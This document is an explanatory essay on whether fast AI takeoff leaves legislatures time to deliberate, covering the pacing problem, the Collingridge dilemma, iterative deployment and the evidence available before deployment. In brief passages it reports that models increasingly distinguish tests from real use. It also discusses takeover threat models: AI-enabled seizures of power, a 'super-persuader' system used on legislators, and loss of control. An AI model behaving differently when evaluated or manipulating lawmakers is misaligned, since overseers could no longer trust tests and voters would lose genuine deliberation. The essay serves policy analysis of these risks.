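# Fast AI takeoff, democratic deliberation, and what legislators can know before deployment

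## What fast takeoff, deliberation and deployment mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release stronger systems every few months, while a legislature can spend years on a single law. Some people think that if AI improves fast enough, elected bodies will have no chance to study it, debate it and pass laws. Others hold that lawmakers cannot understand a technology until people are using it, so governments learn what to regulate by seeing AI in public use. A third group thinks speed matters less than politics, company influence or a shortage of expertise in parliaments. Part of the disagreement arises because "takeoff", "deliberation" and "deployment" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

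### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years and a slow one lasts decades, though writers draw these lines in different places. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called minutes to days "fast", months or years "moderate", and decades or centuries "slow", according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. No parliament could act within minutes or days, so the dispute about democracy mostly concerns the range Bostrom called moderate. Recent forecasts cover that range too. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* works on a scale of months to years. It measures the time from the first AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply, to "wildly superhuman" systems.

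A takeoff can be gradual and still fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the forecaster Tom Davidson's work, compares this to Mount Everest, where each spot is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away, yet the mountain is steep. AI could go from useful to overwhelming within a single parliamentary term without any sudden jump.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the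 gains soon fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a loop that can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite itself, provided that each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. It also warns that a rising share of AI labour does not prove that such a loop exists. A company might automate its programming and then find that something else limits its progress.

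*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's model of takeoff speed as an equation. The rate of change in intelligence equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of getting further improvement out of more effort. Recursive self-improvement raises the effort, but if the remaining problems get harder at the same time, the two effects can cancel out.

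Ord starts from a common version of this idea, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability, t is time, k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen literally, and shows that other equations give faster-than-exponential growth without any such date. In Ord's account, the real limit is the "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes. If building each successor always takes some fixed period, capability can grow enormously but can't reach infinity on a finite date.

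Generation time also shows how far a law can lag behind AI. If each generation of AI takes six months and a bill takes two years to come into force, the system its drafters studied will by then be four generations behind the latest one. If each generation takes one month, it will be twenty-four generations behind.

### Fast technology and fast social change

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, treats the pace of technical progress and its effect on society as separate things to predict. It leaves open whether the transformation will take months or decades.

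Some definitions of takeoff use only the second clock. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions to the general version of this pattern, meaning periods when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none during the Industrial Revolution, which counts as slow by this standard.

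AI capabilities and their economic effects can advance at different speeds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI improving steadily while most of the economy depends on other things. Output barely changes until AI is close to transforming everything, and then it surges. Lawmakers who watched only economic statistics would get very late warning. The opposite case is just as possible: a laboratory makes a sudden advance, and businesses take years to reorganise around it. That delay gives a legislature extra time to regulate how people use the system, but not to address dangers inside the laboratory, which can arise before the system has any customers.

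According to the textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the distinction matters for government because a slow takeoff leaves time to correct safety measures that fail and time for institutions to coordinate.

### What deliberation requires

Democratic deliberation is public reasoning about a decision among citizens or their representatives. It requires more than a vote. Participants need reasonably accurate information, and they have to give reasons and respond to other people's. Those who will live with the result need a way to take part, and a good enough argument must still be able to change the outcome.

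Scholars of "responsible innovation", who study how societies can steer new technologies, ask for much the same. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe an ideal process in which a wide range of people explore possible effects in advance and examine their own motives, and their discussion influences the direction and pace of innovation. They also report a standing complaint that public engagement in such exercises tends to stay marginal because the important commitments are made earlier and elsewhere. The complaint fits AI well because, as Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions about the strongest systems, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A parliamentary hearing held after those decisions can fail to change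 anything, even if it is open and well informed.

Information and inclusion can conflict. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland warns against treating science as a complete answer to political problems and against treating the popular will as the authority on matters of fact. Askland proposes instead that the public and its representatives receive accurate accounts of new technologies and then argue about what to do.

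Deliberating is therefore different from legislating quickly. In one afternoon, a parliament can suspend its rules and pass a bill that few members have read. The resulting law is valid even though nobody has deliberated. Delay is not evidence of deliberation either. Marchant describes legislators who all agree that a statute is out of date but leave it in force for years because they cannot agree on a replacement.

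### From a noticed problem to an enforced rule

Lawmaking begins when somebody notices a problem and persuades legislators to take it up, which alone can take years. Legislatures can deal with only a small share of the issues before them, and Marchant and colleagues describe how an issue often has to wait for a brief "window", frequently opened by a disaster. Next, officials or legislative staff draft a bill. Committees hear witnesses and propose amendments, and the chambers debate and vote. If two chambers pass different versions, they must agree on one text.

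A statute is often only an outline, and agencies then write the detailed rules. In the United States, agencies normally publish a draft, take public comments and build a record strong enough to survive a challenge in court. Companies need time to comply, and inspectors need staff and evidence before they can penalise anyone. Legislators may not return to the subject for decades.

Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) recounts how the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 with rules for systems built for specific purposes and no definition of general-purpose AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted their own positions, and the three institutions met to negotiate a common text. In the last weeks of 2023, they were still fighting over how to treat frontier models, the most capable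 AI models at the time. This had become the central dispute, though the 2021 proposal had not addressed it.

Emborg would let the Commission update parts of the law by itself, subject to objection from the Parliament or the Council, and accepts that this may reduce democratic legitimacy. The size of the loss depends on which stage is shortened. Cutting hearings reduces debate, while hiring more inspectors speeds up enforcement without affecting debate.

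### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two ideas dominate writing on law and new technology, and people often run them together.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Marchant's chapter in the 2011 book describes a "growing gap between the rate of technological change and management of that change" by legal means. The chapter describes two dimensions of this gap: many laws are written as if technology and society will stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

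The US Clean Air Act shows what can happen when a law assumes that conditions won't change. In 1990 Congress tied a series of penalties for smoggy areas to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Marchant sees two possible responses to the pacing problem, slowing technology down or making law more adaptable, and considers the first highly unlikely. Marchant also acknowledges that delay can be useful, because a law passed too early can lock in a poor technical choice.

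The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that society can still control a technology early in its life, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow." In his example, people could easily have changed the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that control gets harder because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and groups form with an interest in keeping it.

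The Collingridge dilemma is different from the pacing problem, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) suggests that it is, in a sense, simply the pacing problem restated. A parliament that could pass and enforce a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to do about cars. Cars also took decades to spread, so the difficulty was not that they spread too fast.

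Lawmakers can also have the facts and still fail to act. The United States came close to this with the Delaney Clause, a 1958 ban on any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress changed the law only in 1996, though a lack of knowledge was not what delayed it.

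The pacing problem is about time, and the Collingridge dilemma is about what is known and when. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) observes that they can make each other worse. Neither proves that control must fail. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. His remedy was to favour technologies and decisions that are easy to correct.

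### Deployment, internal deployment and testing

Deployment means making an AI system available to users outside the company that built it. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own unreleased system, so "before deployment" often does not mean "before anyone uses it". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. A model used this way can help build its successor before the public has seen either model.

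Outsiders learn about internal deployment mainly from what the company chooses to disclose. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Legislators who read the estimate therefore cannot check the main evidence for it.

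A third source of knowledge is testing before release, in which the developer, an outside auditor or a government body examines a system under controlled conditions. Eguiluz and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", where developers train and test systems under official supervision before putting them on the market, and the authorities can halt the work if serious risks appear. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a US bill that would go further, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

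Tests can show that an AI system is able to write a working cyberattack, but they are much worse at showing how many people will ask for one, or what schoolchildren will do with a system that writes essays. Those facts come from use, which is the main argument for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each in turn. Iterative deployment works only if each system is a small step up from the last. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make the jump between releases so large that society never gets to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

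### The three claims at issue

One claim is that a fast takeoff would leave too little time for democratic deliberation, because AI would pass through several generations between a bill's first hearing and its enforcement. To address this concern, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends raising awareness now, so that getting up to speed takes less time when the crucial decisions arrive. Whether the claim holds depends on how fast AI and legislatures move, and on how much of the debate and drafting can happen in advance.

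Another claim is that lawmakers know too little before deployment. If this is right, an extra year of hearings would help only a little, because the missing facts do not exist until people use the system. But tests, internal deployment and experience with earlier models produce evidence before a release, so the claim is weaker if that evidence is good.

The last is that legislatures lack the expertise to use the information that already exists. Carvão and colleagues describe legislators who face a vast number of AI bills and competing expert testimony, with no standard way to compare proposals. Chesterman notes that the leading companies increasingly control the expertise that effective regulation depends on. A parliament without this expertise could have plenty of time and full test results and still misread the results, or rely on the companies it is supposed to regulate to interpret them.

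## The case that fast AI progress leaves democracies no time to decide

In the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In only four years, models had already gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. He thinks it is usually better for governments not to use their grave powers in haste, but he worries that their pace may be too slow for AI.

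### The argument and its condition

Amodei does not set the argument out formally, but his version and others like it rest on four premises:

1. There may be a fast takeoff, lasting months or a few years.
2. Some of the changes that follow will be impossible, or extremely costly, to reverse.
3. A legislature needs years to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a rule and put the rule into force, and faster AI does little to shorten those years.
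4. Legislators cannot usefully start before the problem is visible.

If all four are true, events will settle some important questions before any democratic decision can affect them. Written as an inequality, the condition for deliberation to work is:

n + u + a + i < min(X, L)

Here n, u, a and i are the times a legislature needs to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a response and implement that response. X is the time until the change becomes irreversible, and L is how long a rule designed for the problem as it first appeared would still work. Timing starts when the problem first becomes detectable, and min(X, L) is the shorter of the two limits.

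As a hypothetical example, suppose a legislature takes 3 months to notice a problem, 6 to understand it, 12 to agree on a law and 12 to implement it, for a total of 33 months. If the damage becomes permanent after 48 months, the law arrives in time to prevent that. But if the technology changes enough in 24 months to make the law useless, it fails anyway. If AI progress runs ten times faster and the legislature doesn't speed up, the damage becomes permanent in under 5 months and the law becomes useless in under 2.5. Both limits pass before the legislature understands the problem, which takes 9 months.

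Legislators can restart L by updating their draft as the technology changes, though each update may reopen an agreement that took months to reach. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because a parliament can use ample time badly, and a law passed on time achieves nothing if the people it regulates have become powerful enough to ignore it. Deliberation can therefore fail in three ways: the decision comes after the harm, the rule is obsolete when it takes effect, or power has shifted so far that the decision no longer binds anyone.

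### When the decision comes after the harm

The philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine all the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Second World War would last about seven months, with three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all be founded in under eight months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

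MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research may accelerate, but people will still think, talk and learn at the old speed, and institutions will keep to their schedules. If people and institutions sped up by the same factor as research, history would take the same course and only the dates would change. They compare the uneven speedup to a century that takes its normal hundred years but in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a real example, they cite the key US advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, which took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

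Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would have taken a different and far riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. His account is good evidence that haste makes decisions worse, but weaker evidence about democracy, because a small group around the president made the decision without public debate. The thought experiment also assumes that crises would accelerate along with research. Some would, such as an attack by AI systems on computer networks. But in a confrontation between two governments, the other side would still have to consult its own ministers and generals, who would be no quicker than before.

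MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, unless countries agree to slow down. After allowing for slow physical experiments, they calculate that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would be enough, and they project at least a ten-billion-fold increase in what AI can contribute. Their conclusion would still hold if that projection were a thousand times too high. The bigger uncertainty is whether extra thinking can make up for experiments that take a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development and particle physics to speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

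*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI has already begun to accelerate its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. This amounts to testing whether r is above 1 in the equation Ord starts from. By the paper's rough calibration, r is above 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. They base this on Anthropic engineers' own report that AI had made them four times as productive, spread over the 16 points models had gained since February 2025, and they consider the engineers' figure very likely too high. The feedback is therefore not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

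The argument about time can succeed without such acceleration, because L may already be too short for a legislature to meet the condition at the present pace of releases.

### When the rule is obsolete on arrival

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives an example of a rule that may be becoming outdated. Some governments use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, to decide which models must meet safety requirements. Developers have since found that they can get better results by letting a finished model do more calculation each time it answers, so a model below the legal threshold may now perform like one above it. This is another instance of the pacing problem, since Bengio and colleagues find that the best systems improve over months while major legislation takes years.

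Fast AI progress creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence leave people unprotected. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge stressed the expense of controlling a technology late, while Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with the harm that may happen before it is controlled.

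Faster AI progress makes the dilemma worse by leaving less time to gather evidence, which may also get harder to gather. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests before deployment could miss a dangerous capability. In the inequality, X and L shrink while u may grow.

Anthropic has run into the problem of acting early when writing its own rules. Amodei writes that when the company sets itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, but changing a statute is much harder. Anthropic therefore concentrated in 2025 on transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents. It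 hoped this information would help legislators write better-targeted laws later.

By June 2026 Amodei believed the evidence had arrived, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He also feared that governments' first responses were at least a year behind the technology. If he is right about both, legislators have only a short period in which they know enough and still have time to act. In a fast takeoff there might be no such period, because the evidence that justified a law would arrive too late for the law to help.

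Some rules, however, stay useful longer than others. A compute threshold can become outdated in a few years because it depends on how developers build models. A duty to report serious incidents and Amodei's proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own people do not depend on that. Legislators who expect fast change can choose rules with a longer L, although broad rules leave more for agencies and courts to interpret.

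### When power shifts before institutions react

A law that is passed in time and suits the technology can still fail if the people it regulates no longer have to obey it. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, described how this might happen in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026), an interview with Selcuk Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies.

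The public can see new data centres, and some American communities campaign against them, but it cannot see a company improving its algorithms on chips it already owns. Davidson thinks such improvement could conceivably compress ten years of AI progress into one. A company making such rapid progress might keep its best systems for its own research, partly to get ahead of competitors and partly because a system that is good at ordinary software work may also be good at hacking. A few hundred or a few thousand people would then control the technology while everyone else judged AI by weaker public products. Davidson contrasts this with Facebook. Many people think governments regulated social media too late, but the public at least had a decade or two to argue about a product it could see.

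Davidson also argues that AI systems built to follow every instruction would remove a check on leaders. Presidents and generals depend on thousands of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse an illegal order or delay it. A head of government could replace much of the civil service with obedient AI systems, or a company's chief executive could use millions of them to seek political power. Amodei likewise writes of a "surprise seizure of power", perhaps through a drone army that obeys unlawful orders or mass surveillance that existing civil liberties law was not written to address. He worries that neither governments nor companies, presumably including his own, can safely have sole control of such systems.

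Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change might give political elites a temporary spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions. Even a brief advantage would be enough if they used it to rewrite election law or fill the courts with loyal judges, and this need not look like a coup. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also raise the possibility of a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such a system were used on legislators, parliament would still meet and vote, but its members' consent would no longer show that they had weighed the decision for themselves.

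This is the most speculative part of the case. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence is coming and work out what would follow, without arguing that it is likely. Davidson told Gultasli that the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years is perhaps 50%, but that is a personal judgement and doesn't measure the chance of a seizure of power. Even a fairly small chance of a seizure would matter, because democracies usually survive bad decisions by letting voters and courts correct them later, and a successful seizure could remove both checks.

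### From harder to impossible

All of this shows that fast AI progress would make deliberation harder, but not that it would make deliberation impossible. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't make the stronger claim either. They write that "by default" there will be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, and then propose ways to change the default. Deliberation would be impossible only if a legislature failed the condition whatever it did, and each of the four premises leaves it something to do.

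The weakest premise is the fourth, that legislators cannot usefully start before a problem is visible. Years before anyone builds a suitable autonomous weapon, a parliament can debate whether the police may use one. Legislators can then do much of the work of understanding the issue and reaching agreement before the problem appears, and trigger rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met, could shorten the rest. But early debate only covers problems that somebody foresees, and Anthropic's lists of requirements show how badly even a well-informed company can guess. Legislators are also hard to interest. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, AI looked to most of them like another consumer app or cryptocurrency.

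The speed of AI progress is not fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and they think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. Ordinary citizens can evidently react to AI faster than Congress does. But refusing a building permit is not a considered decision about AI, and it would not stop a company from improving its software on existing chips.

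Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, calls "speed or democracy" a false choice in *The 30-Day problem* (2026). Enow starts from a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, while staying within existing law. The directive suggests that democratic governments can adopt AI quickly, at least on paper. But restraining AI usually takes new legislation, which the companies and agencies that benefit from the technology have strong reasons to resist.

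Many of the changes are also reversible. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, a legislature can introduce wage insurance, look at the results and adjust the payments the following year. People who lose their jobs before the law passes are harmed, but the country can still decide what to do. It is fair to call democratic deliberation "impossible" only when nobody foresaw the problem, it developed out of public view and nobody can undo it. Most questions about AI policy do not meet those conditions, though a sudden leap in capability inside a company could.

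### Four conclusions from the same argument

People who accept that AI is outrunning legislatures still disagree about which part of the inequality to change.

Slowing the frontier would lengthen both X and L. Davidson told Gultasli that it was not yet time for a pause, but that a coordinated one might become absolutely necessary. Because an agreement with China would take a long time to negotiate, he wants governments to have one ready before a crisis begins.

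Amodei's essay calls for legislation now. He wants the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He believes that public alarm will make politicians move faster than usual for a time. Yet his proposal is vulnerable to the problems he describes. It relies on a compute threshold, which is the kind of rule Bengio and colleagues use to show how rules become obsolete. It also gives the government power to block deployment, but Davidson worries most about systems that a company might never deploy.

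People who agree that AI is moving very fast still disagree about when to regulate it. Davidson's *The Danger of Runaway AI* (2023) called for governments to license frontier developers immediately, because rules made after the danger appeared might come into force too late. Anthropic thought at the time that a law written so early might well miss the real risks. By 2026 the two had nearly swapped positions. Amodei wanted binding rules, while Davidson, who thinks governments made an enormous mistake when they stifled nuclear energy in its infancy, told Gultasli that transparency was the main measure he firmly supported. Both believed throughout that AI was moving very fast, so their disagreement was about how much anyone knew about the risks.

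A third approach is to shorten a, the time spent reaching agreement, by giving more power to fewer people. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a transition to superintelligence may call for changing constitutions quickly and imposing global arrangements far faster than countries negotiate treaties. They do not specify who should hold such powers, but presidents and prime ministers would be the obvious candidates. Davidson considers this route extremely dangerous. If a government can amend the constitution in a week, the constitution does little to stop it from keeping itself in office, so speeding up decisions this way could make it easier to seize power. Amodei tries to limit the danger by confining the government's blocking power to the four named risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

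The last approach is to make institutions faster while keeping them democratic. Enow suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies decide within them, subject to audit. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building and testing AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and to remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI. Davidson imagines two governments explaining their constraints to AI systems, which would compare thousands of possible arms agreements and return a proposal within a day for human leaders to accept or reject.

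Tools like these could greatly reduce the time it takes to understand a problem and draft a compromise. They would help less with persuading voters who stand to lose from the compromise, which is slow work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that human brains and institutional schedules would remain bottlenecks. Legislators would also need good reason to trust the tools before an emergency began, but the most likely suppliers are the companies that legislators are trying to regulate.

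## The case that governments learn about a technology by seeing it used

Tools that speed up debate and drafting don't help a legislature that lacks the relevant facts, and some facts about a technology appear only once people use it. When OpenAI began offering language models to outside users, it prepared for the abuses that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content from its GPT-3 model and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. People also used the models to write spam for dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies, two uses that had featured less prominently in the company's risk assessments than political influence operations. A parliamentary committee would probably have predicted these uses no better than the company that built the models.

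### What a test before release leaves out

The effects of a general-purpose tool depend on how millions of people use it and change their behaviour in response. Engineers can measure how much fuel a new car burns before anyone buys it, but they can't tell from the engine how much more people will drive because each mile is cheaper. That extra driving can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The article argues that such responses matter most for technologies with many possible uses, such as smartphones, which have affected road safety and teenagers' social lives. It also lists AI among "weakly defined" technologies, meaning that the name covers many capabilities with different risks. A rule aimed at everything called AI can therefore burden harmless activities and still miss dangerous ones.

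Software that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into its next predictions. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use feedback loops like this one to argue that AI and its surroundings form a complex system. The overall behaviour of such a system is hard to work out even from good knowledge of its parts, and a laboratory test of an AI model examines only one of them.

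The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can gather it all. Amodei mentions this "Hayekian point" as a reason regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. With AI, a nurse might learn which questions about medicines a chatbot tends to get wrong, and a teacher might learn which homework no longer shows what a pupil knows. They could not have told a committee these things in advance, because they learned them by using AI. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that the Collingridge dilemma identifies a problem of timing without explaining its cause, and suggests that the knowledge needed to act is often unavailable to any single person.

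Hayek thought market prices brought scattered knowledge together. Many of AI's harms have no price, so after deployment thousands of people can each know a little about a problem that no official has heard of. Someone still has to collect what they know, through complaints, surveys, lawsuits or compulsory reports.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim is that lawmakers cannot understand a technology before people use it. If that is true, they have no reason to hold hearings before deployment. If only the weaker claim is true, that they understand it much better afterwards, they should hold hearings both before and after deployment.

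The strong claim is false as a general rule. OpenAI did foresee political manipulation and malware, though it misjudged their relative importance. Scientists also already understand the mechanisms behind some risks. If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, biologists can describe the risk before anyone tries it.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, adds that a technology's effects can be more or less predictable. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far more accurately than those of the first cars, because they had decades of experience with cars. Lawmakers are usually in a similar position with a new AI model, since they can study how people used earlier models. The comparison is weaker if the new model can do things that no earlier model could.

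The weaker claim has better support. Carvão and colleagues cite research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. This is a good reason to watch how people use AI and revise laws accordingly, but it doesn't follow that legislators should wait for such evidence before passing any laws.

### How OpenAI came to favour iterative deployment

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared malicious uses. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's later explanation. OpenAI had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that "discontinuous" world, the weak systems of the time were useful mainly as practice, so OpenAI treated them with more caution than their abilities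 warranted. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous" world, OpenAI believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and it releases systems partly to do so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but says it led the company to iterative deployment. He argues that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each level of AI capability, because society and technology "co-evolve". Alongside iterative deployment, he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments to solve serious problems before it goes any further.

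Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. Fortune (2025) reported that he considers the GPT-2 release an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it had learned at each one. If he is right, the lack of a disaster is not evidence that the caution was wasted. His version of iterative deployment is more demanding, because a company would have to hold back a stronger system while people studied a weaker one. A company that releases every model as soon as it is ready may also call this iterative deployment, but that practice does not guarantee legislators time to learn anything before the next release.

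OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that companies and governments should measure AI's effect on jobs in practice, since it has been hard to predict, partly because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people. It recommends minimal new regulation for almost all uses of AI at its 2025 level. But OpenAI warns that if superintelligence develops and spreads faster than any earlier technology, typical regulation may not be able to do much, and the company would probably need to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries. By OpenAI's own account, the case for learning through use is much weaker in a fast takeoff. OpenAI wants accountability to public institutions either way, but under its plan legislatures would add little to existing law if AI progresses normally, and executive agencies would take the lead if it does not.

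### Why an early law might miss

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They describe statutes as "sticky" because businesses reorganise around a new law, and the people who make a living from compliance gain an interest in keeping it. Laws can therefore become as entrenched as technologies. California's flammability rule for furniture, for example, effectively became a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants spread into homes across the country before people understood the harm to their health.

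Dickinson and Frazier see the same danger in compute thresholds. Legislators wanted to regulate only the largest models, but as developers use more computing power, ordinary models exceed the threshold too. The *International AI Safety Report* described the opposite error, in which a dangerous model stays below the threshold, and a single outdated threshold can produce both errors at once.

They would rely mainly on courts. People defamed by a chatbot or injured by an autonomous machine can already sue under general legal principles, and the lawsuit may bring out facts about the failure that no legislator could have anticipated. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a House subcommittee similar advice in 2025. He argued that personal computing and the internet flourished in America because they were largely "born free". State legislatures had introduced more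 than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. Thierer wanted Congress to stop most such rules with a "learning period moratorium" and let existing consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law deal with any harm.

A moratorium gives legislators time but doesn't ensure that they learn anything, and Thierer's testimony proposes no measurement or reporting to go with it. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, is more careful on this point. He criticises proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companions remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may start to ignore more important warnings. He wants such laws to include data gathering and a sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless the legislature renewed it.

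A made-up calculation shows how much the argument for waiting depends on laws being hard to change. Suppose some use of AI causes $10 billion of harm a year and a well-aimed law would prevent all of it. A law written today has a 40% chance of being well aimed, while a law written after two years of watching the technology has an 80% chance. Over ten years:

- Passing a law today and never changing it prevents $40 billion of harm on average.
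- Waiting two years prevents $64 billion.
- Passing a law today and replacing it after two years prevents $72 billion.

Waiting is still better if the early law costs more than $8 billion over those two years, if the legislature would never replace it, or if the law blocks the deployment that would have taught legislators how to improve it. Dickinson and Frazier are pessimistic about revision because voters tend to reward visible action more than patient experiment. If they are wrong about that, their case for waiting is much weaker.

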